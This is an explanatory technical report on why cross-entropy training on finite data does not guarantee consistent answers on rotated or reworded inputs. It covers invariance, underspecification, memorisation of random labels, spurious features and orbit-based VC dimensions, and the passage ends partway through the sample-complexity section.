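# Why cross-entropy training on finite data does not guarantee consistent answers on transformed inputs

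## What does cross-entropy training ask of a model, and what is consistency?

Cross-entropy training is the usual way to fit a model that chooses among possible answers, such as an image classifier that labels the object in a photograph or a language model that predicts the next word of a text. It compares the model's probabilities with the known correct answers, one example at a time, and adjusts the model to make the correct answers more probable. People who use such a model usually also expect its answers to be consistent. If it recognises a car in an upright photograph, it should recognise the same car when the photograph is turned on its side, and it should answer a question the same way when the question is reworded. Whether the training ensures this depends on exactly what it minimises and what "the same way" means.

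### Empirical risk and cross-entropy

A training set is a finite list of examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, each of which pairs an input with its correct label. A hypothesis class is the set of functions that training could return. For a neural network, the class contains every function that the network computes at some setting of its weights. A class is rich if its functions can label the same inputs in many different ways, and the VC dimension measures this richness.

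The goal is a function with a low expected loss on new inputs, where the loss is a number that grows as the function's answer gets worse. Nobody can compute that expectation, because nobody knows the distribution from which the inputs come. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991), set out the standard substitute, which is to average the loss over the training examples instead:

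$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i)).$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing a function in the class for which this average is lowest, and there may be several. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) defines the ERM choice as a member of the set of minimisers, without specifying which. If several functions in the class give every training example its label, they are all fitting functions, and ERM on the count of training errors may return any of them.

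Cross-entropy is one choice of $L$. It compares two probability distributions, $p$ and $q$, by the sum $-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$. When $p$ puts all its weight on the correct label, every other term vanishes (University of Maryland lecture slides, 2018), leaving minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$. If it is 0.1, the loss is $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.303$, about 22 times as large. The loss is zero only when the probability is 1. Minimising the average loss is equivalent to maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. Vapnik presents maximum likelihood as an instance of ERM.

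### Transformations, orbits and symmetry

A transformation is a change to the input that should leave the right answer unchanged or change it in a known way. The mathematics is simplest when the transformations form a group. A group is a set of operations that includes doing nothing and, for each operation, one that undoes it. Performing any two of them in succession has the same effect as performing a single operation in the set. *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao, Montasser and Blum, 2022) uses the four rotations of an image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. A turn of 270 degrees undoes a turn of 90, and two turns of 90 make one of 180. The paper also uses a smaller group on the numbers −2, −1, 1 and 2, whose two operations are doing nothing and flipping the sign, $x \mapsto -x$.

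The orbit of an input is the set of all versions of it that the group can produce. Under the quarter turns, a photograph has an orbit of four images, or fewer if it looks the same after a turn, as a centred disc does. Under the sign flip, the orbits are {1, −1} and {2, −2}. If one input lies in the orbit of another, the two have the same orbit, so the group divides all possible inputs into orbits that do not overlap.

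A function $f$ is invariant if $f(gx) = f(x)$ for every operation $g$ in the group and every input $x$. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) describes an invariant function as one that is constant on each orbit. Squaring is invariant to the sign flip, since $(-x)^2 = x^2$. A function is equivariant if $f(gx) = g f(x)$, where the $g$ on the right acts on the output. Cubing is equivariant to the sign flip but not invariant, since $(-x)^3 = -x^3$. A program that draws an outline around a car should be equivariant to rotation, so that the outline turns with the photograph. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) treats invariance as the special case of equivariance in which the operation does nothing to the output.

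Choosing a group assumes that its transformations preserve the correct label, and this assumption can be false. A handwritten 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9, so a digit classifier that was invariant to half turns would have to get one of them wrong. Shao and colleagues explicitly assume that every input in the orbit of a natural example has that example's label. Here "invariance" means the strict property, though some of the literature also uses the word more loosely. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) lists "local invariance", "insensitivity" and "approximate invariance" as relatives of the strict property.

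### Why rewordings are harder

Even for images, some useful transformations do not form a group. Cropping a photograph discards pixels that another crop cannot restore. Paraphrases are even less like a group, because no fixed rewording operation applies to every sentence, and a substitution that preserves the meaning of one sentence can change the meaning of another.

Sameness of meaning also comes in degrees. *What Is a Paraphrase?* (Bhagat and Hovy, 2013) contrasts the logical definition of a paraphrase, which requires exact equivalence, with the linguistic one, which accepts approximate equivalence. It lists 25 kinds of change that produce approximate paraphrases. One example replaces buses that "seat" 40 students with buses that "cram in" 40 students, which changes the opinion expressed but not the bus described. Another goes from "slim" to "slender" to "skinny". Each step is small, but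 the differences can add up, whereas an image stays in its orbit after any number of quarter turns. One of the loosest examples pairs "Google bought YouTube" with "Google is in talks to buy YouTube". A model can correctly give different answers about who owns YouTube after reading each of these sentences, because the purchase is complete only in the first.

People also disagree about what counts as a paraphrase. Two annotators who judged sentence pairs for Bhagat and Hovy agreed with a kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *What's Mine becomes Yours*, Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024) collected up to 21 judgments per exchange from American news interviews. When a guest suggested that the money may help and the host replied that it can't hurt, nine of 20 annotators called the reply a paraphrase. Across three samples of exchanges, Krippendorff's alpha,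 which also corrects for chance, ranged from 0.19 to 0.32. Interviews are a hard case because their paraphrases depend on context, so people should disagree less often about reworded exam questions.

Rewording an answer can change whether it fits the question. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded the answer choices of multiple-choice tests, and two annotators checked a sample by hand. One question asked for two terms that describe weather. The original choice, "wind direction and amount of erosion", had become a clause about how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows. Both annotators objected that a clause is not two terms. People disagree even about synonym swaps. Bhagat and Hovy's annotators accepted 95% of them, while *Say It Another Way* (2025) reports that judgments of naturalness and meaning were especially subjective for synonym substitution.

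So when a model changes its answer after a rewording, the rewording may be at fault. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) partly addresses this by scoring models only on rewordings that have passed a validation step. It also uses deterministic decoding, which makes a model return the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt, so that random sampling cannot be mistaken for inconsistency. Language models assign a probability to a question's wording as well as to its answer, but only the answer is expected to stay the same across rewordings. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that two paraphrases need not receive similar probabilities as texts, because they carry different amounts of information.

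### Agreement without correctness

Consistency is agreement between a model's answers to related inputs, whether or not the answers are correct. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no settled definition. Their semantic consistency requires $f(X) = f(Y)$ whenever $X$ and $Y$ mean the same thing, which is invariance with inputs related by shared meaning instead of by a group of transformations. Their negational consistency requires opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation, which is a form of equivariance.

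In statistics, consistency is a property of a learning method. Vapnik calls empirical risk minimization (ERM) consistent if the risk of the function it chooses converges to the lowest risk in the class as the number of training examples grows without limit. This report uses the word for a property of one trained model, which holds or fails on inputs that anyone can give the model now.

For a photograph of a car and a rotated copy of it, there are four possible outcomes:

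| Outcome | Answer to the original | Answer to the copy | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | car | car | yes |
| One right | car | truck | no |
| Both wrong, agreeing | truck | truck | yes |
| Both wrong, disagreeing | truck | ship | no |

Two wrong answers can differ only if there are at least three possible labels. Accuracy on both the originals and the copies sets an upper limit on inconsistency. If a model is right on 90% of the originals and 90% of the copies, at most 20% of the pairs contain an error, so its answers can differ on at most 20% of the pairs. Accuracy on the original, upright photographs alone gives no such limit.

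In the other direction there is no limit at all. Take the function that returns "car" for every input. It satisfies $f(gx) = f(x)$ for any group whatever, so it is perfectly invariant and perfectly consistent, and it is right only as often as the input happens to show a car. (Equivariance is harder to satisfy by doing nothing: a constant function is equivariant to the sign flip only if the constant is zero.)

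A real model can be more consistent than another and still be less accurate. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested several small models on medical questions in varying prompt styles. Gemma 2 had the highest consistency scores on every dataset, from 0.845 to 0.888, and the lowest accuracy, from 33.0% to 43.5%. Llama 3.2 was less consistent, at 0.774 to 0.807, but more accurate, at 49.0% to 65.0%. These figures show that neither score can substitute for the other. However, the study's conclusion that consistency and accuracy are independent dimensions goes too far, because a model that is always right must also be consistent.

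Improving accuracy also improves consistency to some extent, so a method that makes a model more consistent may only have made it more accurate. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) separates the two effects for factual questions asked in different languages. It sorts pairs of answers into three groups (both correct, one correct and both incorrect) and measures how often the original method's answers agree within each group. Applying those rates to the new method's mix of groups gives the agreement expected if only accuracy had improved. When the model worked through a question in several languages before answering, agreement was 6 percentage points higher than expected from accuracy alone.

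### A sum over single examples

Suppose that the training set consists of the inputs 1 and 2, both with the label 0, as in the sign-flip example of Shao and colleagues. Writing $p(0 \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to the label 0 on input $x$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[-\log p(0 \mid 1) - \log p(0 \mid 2)\right].$$

This expression does not include the model's outputs at −1 and −2. Changing $p(0 \mid -1)$ from 0.99 to 0.01 therefore does not change the loss, but it can change whether the model's answers at 1 and −1 are consistent.

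Adding a transformed input to the training set adds a separate term to the loss for its output. Suppose the training set contains a photograph of a car and a copy rotated by a quarter turn, both labeled "car", and the only other label is "truck". One model gives "car" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.1 on the copy, for an average loss of (0.105 + 2.303)/2 = 1.204. Another gives it 0.3 on both, and its average loss, $-\ln 0.3$, is also 1.204, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.3 × 0.3. The losses are identical, although only the second model's answers are consistent. Further training would improve both models, and as the probabilities on the original and the copy approached 1, the answers would come to agree because each had separately become right.

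In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose optimising language models directly for self-consistency. They write consistency as a function $\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)$ of two inputs and the model's two outputs, with no correct label. It equals 0 when related inputs receive suitably related outputs and −1 when they don't. The usual training objectives for language models instead score each input separately. Supervised training sums log-probabilities over single pairs of input and correct output, and reinforcement learning sums rewards over single inputs.

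A sum of separate scores for two outputs cannot measure whether they agree, whatever the scores are. Let the outputs $a$ and $b$ each be 0 or 1, and suppose that $u(a) + v(b)$ equals 1 when they agree and 0 when they differ. Adding the two cases of agreement gives $u(0) + v(0) + u(1) + v(1) = 2$. Adding the two cases of disagreement gives the same four terms but a total of 0, which is a contradiction.

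The same weights produce both outputs, so training on one input can still change the answer to another. Pres and colleagues accept that consistent behaviour may emerge from objectives of this form at scale if the process that generates the data has regularities, the model is sufficiently expressive, and the training data has sufficient coverage. For transformed inputs, sufficient coverage means that the training distribution puts enough probability on them. They stress coverage because developers are close to exhausting the data they can easily obtain and the inconsistencies persist.

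## Can a model fit every training label and still contradict itself?

A model can fit every training label and still contradict itself. The training loss depends only on the model's outputs at the training inputs, so two functions that agree on those inputs have the same loss even if they disagree on a transformed copy of one. A rich hypothesis class contains such pairs of functions.

### An existence proof

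Suppose a training input $x$ has label $y$, and a transformed copy $gx$ is not in the training set. The transformation preserves the right answer, so $gx$ should also get the label $y$. If the class can label the $n$ training inputs and $gx$ in every possible way, it contains two functions, $f$ and $h$, that both fit every training label but disagree on $gx$. The function $f$ gives $gx$ the label $y$, while $h$ gives it a different one. So $h$ makes no training errors but contradicts itself on $x$ and $gx$.

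Cross-entropy depends on probabilities, not just labels, so the class must be able to produce any logits on these $n+1$ inputs. A logit is a number that a model converts into a probability. With two labels, a logit $z$ gives the first label probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. If $f$ and $h$ have the same logits on the training inputs, they have the same cross-entropy loss, even if their logits at $gx$ differ.

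Quite small neural networks can fit every training label. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) proves that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can take any chosen values on $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each. The network projects the inputs onto a line, in a direction that keeps them distinct, and then computes a weighted sum of $n$ hinge functions. Each point on the line has its own hinge, which is zero up to a threshold just before that point and rises in a straight line after it. Only the first hinge is nonzero at the first point, so its weight sets the output there. The second hinge is also nonzero at the second point, so its weight corrects the output there, and so on along the line.

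Including $gx$ takes one more hinge, which adds two weights. If $gx$ lies beyond all the training inputs, its hinge is zero on all of them. Changing the weight on that hinge then changes the answer to $gx$ without changing any training output.

Some function classes do not meet the condition. Functions that change only gradually cannot give confident, opposite answers to a photograph and a copy rotated by a hundredth of a degree. In a class that contains only invariant functions, every function gives the same answer to $x$ and $gx$.

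### How many fitting functions are consistent?

Suppose the inputs form $n$ orbits of $k$ members each, there are two possible labels, and the model class can realise every labelling of the inputs. If the training set contains one labelled member of each orbit, it fixes $n$ labels and leaves $n(k-1)$ free, so $2^{n(k-1)}$ functions in the class fit it. Only the function that copies each training label to the rest of its orbit is consistent on every orbit.

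In the sign-flip example, the inputs 1 and 2 both have the label 0, and −1 and −2 are unlabelled. Here $n=2$ and $k=2$, so four functions fit the labels. They assign −1 and −2 the labels (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), respectively, and only the first function is invariant. For ten photographs under the four quarter turns, $n=10$ and $k=4$, so $2^{30}$ (about 1.07 billion) functions fit the labels, and only one is invariant.

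The chance of a consistent model would be one in a billion if training drew a fitting function at random, with equal probability for each. Gradient descent instead adjusts a shared set of weights in small steps, and it reaches some fitting functions far more often than others. The count therefore shows how much the training labels leave open, but we can't use it to predict which function training will return.

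### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether standard image networks can fit arbitrary labels in practice. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 for training, and replaced every training label with a random one. They then trained several networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test images, where guessing gives 10%. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of the random labels without retuning. The CIFAR-10 networks could also fit random labels when the images were random noise.

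Trained on the true labels, without data augmentation or a penalty on large weights, the small Inception network again reached 100% accuracy on the training set and classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. The model class and the training algorithm were the same in both runs, so the difference in test accuracy came from the labels.

The experiment nearly produces the kind of function described in the existence proof. Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, and the networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption. Such a network could presumably also fit upright photographs with true labels alongside rotated copies with wrong ones. It would then label every upright photograph correctly and contradict itself on every pair. Nobody would train a network that way, but the example suggests that gradient descent can reach such functions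 when given training data that they fit.

In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10's true labels and 20 on one fixed set of random labels, each from different random starting weights. As training went on, the random-label networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on new images they became more confident and disagreed more with one another. Across starting weights, the label predicted for a new image was uniformly distributed, as it would be if each network were drawn at random from all the functions that fit the training labels. Disagreement among the true-label networks stayed low on both training and new images.

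So counting gives the right answer for a single new image when the labels have no pattern, but a badly wrong one when they do. This comparison is between networks, so it does not measure whether one network gives the same answer to an image and its rotated copy. A network that has memorised its labels might still give both the same answer if the rotation is small. Memorising networks can also learn something general. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) reports that networks trained on random labels with data augmentation learned useful features in most of their layers and fitted the labels only in the last ones.

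### A model with two weights

Functions that fit the same training labels can still disagree on other inputs. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) recall an image classifier that was trained mostly on photographs of cows on green pasture and camels in the desert, and failed to recognise cows on a beach. Even a model with only two weights can have this problem.

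Let each input have a content $c$ (the animal) and a style $s$ (the background), each equal to 1 or −1. The right label is always $c$, so flipping $s$ is a transformation that should leave the answer unchanged. The training set contains only $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The model's logit for the label 1 is $ac+bs$. On both training examples the logit in favour of the right label is $a+b$, and the cross-entropy loss is

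$$\ln\left(1+e^{-(a+b)}\right).$$

The loss depends on the sum of the weights and not on how the sum divides between content and style:

| Weights | Training loss | Logit at (1, −1) | Probability of the right label at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 5 | 0.0025 | −4 | 0.018 |
| a = 5, b = 1 | 0.0025 | 4 | 0.982 |
| a = 6, b = 0 | 0.0025 | 6 | 0.998 |

The first model gives the label 1 a probability of 0.998 at $(1,1)$ and 0.018 at $(1,-1)$, so it confidently gives the two inputs opposite labels. The second gives the right answer to both, with slightly different confidence. Only the third is strictly invariant. More examples of the same two kinds would not distinguish the three models, and neither would a held-out test set from the same source, because all three are always right on it.

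This class is far too small for the existence proof, because every function in it gives $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ opposite logits. A rich enough class is guaranteed to contain functions that fit the training labels and still contradict themselves, but a small class can contain them too.

None of the three models minimises the loss, because unregularised cross-entropy has no finite minimiser here. The loss falls whenever $a+b$ grows and never reaches zero. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove the general result for linear classifiers in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. If some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, moving further in the direction of those weights always lowers the loss, so the gradient is not zero at any finite point. Gradient descent with a small enough step size then drives the loss towards zero, while the weights grow without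 limit and the model becomes more confident on every training example. The weights grow slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

Greater confidence on the training data does not correct the model's answer at $(1,-1)$. Doubling the weights of the first model to $a=2$ and $b=10$ cuts the training loss to about 0.000006, but it also cuts the probability of the right label at $(1,-1)$ from 0.018 to 0.0003. Gradient descent would not double the weights in this example, because it raises $a$ and $b$ by equal amounts. Starting from $a=1$ and $b=5$, it would leave the logit at $(1,-1)$ at exactly −4, so the contradiction would remain however long training went on.

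### When a low loss does imply consistency

The population loss is the average loss over the whole distribution of inputs and labels. A low population loss is sufficient for consistent answers on transformed inputs if the transformation preserves the true label probabilities and the training distribution covers the transformed inputs well enough.

Let $p^*(x)$ be the true label probabilities given the input $x$, and let $f(x)$ be the model's. The total-variation distance (TV) between two probability distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no label has positive probability under both. With two labels, it is the absolute difference between the first label's probabilities under the two distributions.

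The excess loss is the population cross-entropy minus the lowest value that any function could achieve. It equals the average over inputs of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p^*(x)$ to $f(x)$, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Suppose that the excess loss is at most $\varepsilon$. Pinsker's inequality states that the total-variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, so

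$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{TV}\big(p^*(x), f(x)\big) \le \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}.$$

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove the two-label counterpart of this step, with the root-mean-square gap on the left-hand side, in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*.

Now draw $x$ in the same way and transform it. Suppose that no input is more than $C$ times as likely under the distribution of $gx$ as under the original distribution. The average divergence at the transformed inputs is then at most $C\varepsilon$, so the average distance between $p^*(gx)$ and $f(gx)$ is at most $\sqrt{C\varepsilon/2}$. Because the transformation preserves the true probabilities, $p^*(gx)=p^*(x)$. Both of the model's outputs are therefore close to the same target, and the triangle inequality gives

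$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{TV}\big(f(x), f(gx)\big) \le \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}+\sqrt{C\varepsilon/2}.$$

Suppose $\varepsilon=0.02$. If upright and upside-down photographs are equally common, then $C=1$ for a half turn, and the average gap is at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If 90% of the photographs are upright and 10% are upside down, turning them all makes upside-down ones nine times as common, so $C=9$ and the bound is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. At $C=81$, when about 1.2% of the photographs are upside down, the bound reaches 1, so it rules nothing out. The bound limits only the average gap, and an average of 0.2 could mean a small difference on every photograph or a complete reversal on one in five.

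Without coverage, no finite $C$ exists, so there is no guarantee. In the two-weight example, suppose the population, like the training set, contains only $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. With $a=1$ and $b=5$, the excess population loss is only 0.0025. If $C$ were 1, the average gap could be at most 0.07, but it is 0.98. If the other two inputs, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, instead make up 10% of the population, this model's population loss rises to about 0.40. The consistent model, with $a=5$ and $b=1$, has a loss of about 0.004, which is roughly 100 times smaller.

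Accuracy gives a simpler bound on how often the labels themselves can disagree. If a model has error rates of $e_1$ on the originals and $e_2$ on the transformed copies, its answers agree on at least $1-e_1-e_2$ of the pairs. Coverage ensures that $e_2$ is at most $Ce_1$, so with $e_1=2\%$ and $C=9$, the answers agree on at least 80% of the pairs. The same bound applies to two models on the same inputs, and their agreement can be as low as the bound allows. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives an example with two versions of a language model that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Each is right on 60% of the inputs, but they give the same answer on only 20%, which is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4.

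The other condition, that the true label probabilities are invariant, can also fail, and then even a perfect fit to the population is inconsistent. Suppose content matches the label 75% of the time and style matches it 90% of the time, independently of content once the label is known. The true odds in favour of the label 1 are then 27 to 1 at $(1,1)$ and 1 to 3 at $(1,-1)$, so the function with the lowest possible cross-entropy changes its answer when only the style changes. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, for certain linear and polynomial models, ERM keeps using a feature like style even with infinite data, though their main analysis uses squared error instead of cross-entropy. They also show that ERM finds the right solution when the label depends on the whole input in the same way in training and in use.

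Neither the coverage bound nor the accuracy bound holds if training loss or training error replaces its population counterpart. The networks that memorised random labels had almost no training errors, but they erred on about 90% of new images, which makes the accuracy bound negative ($1-0.9-0.9$). Wu and colleagues show that training loss and population loss can move in opposite directions. They study logistic regression (cross-entropy training of a linear model with two labels) with noisy labels and at least as many effective features as examples. As gradient descent continues indefinitely, the training loss goes to zero and the population loss grows without bound. Stopping early avoids this, although their guarantee assumes a stopping time chosen with knowledge of the true parameters. In general, the gap between the two losses depends on the richness of the model class and the number of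 examples.

### Underspecification

Held-out data from the training distribution give an estimate of the population loss, but D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a good test score is often not enough to show that a model will behave as intended. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. Other researchers call the set of near-optimal models the Rashomon set, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) defines as the models whose training loss is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest in the model class.

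One of their examples has the same structure as the model with two weights. In a simple epidemic model, $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, $\beta-1/D$, so many pairs of values fit them equally well, and some of these pairs predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image-recognition network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also trained 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, all from the same pretrained weights. They tested the copies on ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as blur and pixelation to ImageNet's validation photographs, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unfamiliar settings.

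| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet (standard deviation across copies) | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Accuracy after heavy pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Accuracy after a severe change of contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Disagreement between two copies on ImageNet | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Disagreement between two copies on ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

Across copies of ResNet-50, accuracy on pixelated images varied more than 20 times as much as accuracy on the standard test. Two copies gave different answers on 16% of ImageNet photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs. Part of that increase comes from ObjectNet's difficulty, because models that are usually wrong have more ways to differ. Even on ImageNet, disagreement rises to 24.5% when only the classes shared with ObjectNet are included.

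The table also gives a minimum for how often a single model contradicts itself. ImageNet-C contains copies of the same photographs, so the average ResNet-50 must have been right on the original and wrong on the pixelated copy for at least 75.9 − 19.7 = 56.2% of them. The minimum for BiT is 30.7%. The variation across seeds is small by comparison. Most of the inconsistency under pixelation was common to all 50 copies of the model, and choosing a better seed would have removed little of it. However, changing the seed produces only a few of the functions that fit the training data, which is why D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative.

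They found larger differences between seeds in a language task. They trained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. On the standard test, the correlation between each of the 100 models' scores and human judgments was between 0.87 and 0.90. They then had each model score how similar "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking" are to the same sentence about a doctor or a member of another profession. A model without gender associations should give the two sentences equal scores on average. The correlation between the gap in a model's scores and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. Results on the standard test did not show which models relied heavily on the stereotype.

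Models trained on the same data can disagree on new inputs even when the data contain no noise. *From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026) trained groups of ten small networks on noiseless data from a single process, each from random starting weights, and they extrapolated differently outside the training region. The paper also claims that a model generalises only if the data determine its parameters. This is too strong, since the weights $a=5$ and $b=1$ above generalise perfectly well. However, when the data do not determine the parameters, training is not guaranteed to return such a model. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) shows by simulation that variation between seeds raises the evidence needed to claim that one medical-imaging model outperforms another. For the same reason, a claim that some training method makes models more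 consistent presumably needs repeated runs.

Later experiments with brackets resemble the two-weight example but use a million training examples. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. One rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A stricter rule also requires them to nest properly, so it accepts "(())" and rejects "))((". The training set left out every string on which the two rules disagree. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind. On the omitted strings, some models followed the counting rule and others followed the nesting rule. A few one-layer models based their answers to the omitted strings on the first bracket alone, which they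 did not do on strings like those in training.

The counting rule gives the same answer for any rearrangement of the brackets. This invariance could be desirable or a mistake, depending on which rule the designer intended, and we can't determine that from the strings in the training set.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used the same task to change which rule the models learned. They trained 100 models on the original data, and most of them counted. On average, the models rejected 31.0% of the omitted strings, all of which the nesting rule rejects. The researchers then added strings that both rules reject, which nest properly except for two surplus closing brackets at the end. All 100 retrained models counted, and the average fell to 0.4%. Adding a different set of strings that both rules treat alike raised it to 49.7%. Both rules fitted every training label in all three cases, but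 the proportion of models that learned each rule changed greatly. This is direct evidence against treating the number of fitting functions as a probability.

### Ignoring changes that should matter

The earlier model with $a=1$ and $b=5$, which changed its answer with the background, also wrongly keeps the same answer when the animal changes. It correctly labels $(-1,-1)$ as −1. Changing the content (the animal) but not the style (the background) gives $(1,-1)$, whose correct label is 1. The logit only rises from −6 to −4, so the model still answers −1.

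In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) show that image networks also have this second fault. They built a classifier in which every step is reversible, so its last layer contains as many numbers as the image. It uses the first 1,000 as logits for ImageNet's classes and ignores the rest. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, similar to that of ResNet-18, an ordinary network. They then combined the logits from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first. They could pair almost any visible content with any prediction this way. Using gradient descent, they also found similar pictures, with approximately matching logits, for a standard ResNet-152.

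These pictures are artificial, and ones like them are rare or absent in the training distribution. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the fault partly to cross-entropy. The loss rewards a network for putting enough information about the label into its logits. Once a few features predict the label on the training distribution, using the others does not reduce the loss further.

They tested this explanation with handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. In one version, they added to each training image a single pixel whose position revealed the digit. In another, they gave each digit its own type of background texture. A ResNet made no training errors on either version. When they removed the pixel, its error rate rose to 73.80%, although the digits were unchanged. When they paired the textures with digits at random, the error rate rose to 87.83%, close to the 90% expected from guessing.

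They also tried a modified loss, which penalises the network if the ignored numbers still contain information about the label. For the same reversible network, the new loss lowered the error rate from 57.09% to 34.73% on images without the pixel and from 73.71% to 59.99% on images with random textures. The new loss helped without any training on altered images, but the network still misread about a third of the digits when the pixel was removed.

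## How does the richness of the hypothesis class affect the number of examples needed?

A rich hypothesis class contains many functions that fit the same training labels, so it usually takes more examples to rule out the ones that generalize poorly. Learning theory bounds how many are needed. If the correct label doesn't change under a group of transformations, fewer examples can be enough, but only if the learner uses that invariance.

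### PAC learning and the VC dimension

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A learner receives $m$ labelled examples, drawn at random from an unknown distribution, and returns a function. The function is approximately correct if its error rate on new inputs from the same distribution is at most $\varepsilon$. The learner is probably approximately correct if this happens with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, at least 99% of training sets must lead to a function that errs on at most 5% of new inputs. The sample complexity for a given $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ is the smallest $m$ for which some learner meets this requirement on every distribution the theory allows.

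The calculation is short for a class of $N$ functions, at least one of which makes no errors. A function with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ gets all $m$ examples right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The chance that any such function in the class survives is therefore at most $Ne^{-\varepsilon m}$. This is no more than $\delta$ if

$$m \ge \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

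For 1,000 functions and the values above, 231 examples are enough, and any fitting function will do.

A neural network's class is infinite, so $N$ has to be replaced by the number of different labellings the class can produce on the examples. A class shatters a set of inputs if it can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, take the rules that label a number 1 if it is above some threshold and 0 otherwise. They can give a single number either label, but they cannot give 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger, so their VC dimension is 1. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension $d$ produces at most $(em/d)^d$ labellings of $m$ inputs, if $m$ is at least $d$. For $d=10$ and $m=1000$, this is about $10^{24}$, out of $10^{301}$ possible labellings. The logarithm of this count roughly replaces $\ln N$. If some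 function in the class makes no errors, ERM then needs a number of examples proportional to $d/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors.

### Counting orbits instead of inputs

The ordinary VC dimension ignores symmetry. If the right label is the same throughout an orbit, one labelled member is enough to determine the rest. Shao and colleagues therefore define two measures that count at most one input from each orbit:

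- The VC dimension across orbits is the largest number of inputs, all from different orbits, that the class can label in every possible way.
- The VC dimension of orbits adds a condition: each of those labellings must come from a function that is invariant on the orbits of the chosen inputs.

The VC dimension of orbits is never larger than the VC dimension across orbits, which is never larger than the ordinary VC dimension.

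One example rotates upright photographs by evenly spaced angles. With 100 photographs and eight angles, there are 800 images in 100 orbits. The table gives the measures for several classes. The last class comes from a different example, about birds and their backgrounds.

| Class | VC dimension | Across orbits | Of orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every labelling of the 800 images | 800 | 100 | 100 |
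| Only the invariant labellings | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only labellings that give each upright photograph and its upside-down copy different labels | 700 | 100 | 0 |
| Two rules that look only at the background | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, the label of each upright photograph determines the label of its upside-down copy, which leaves seven free labels per photograph. No function in that class is invariant on any orbit, so the VC dimension of orbits is 0.

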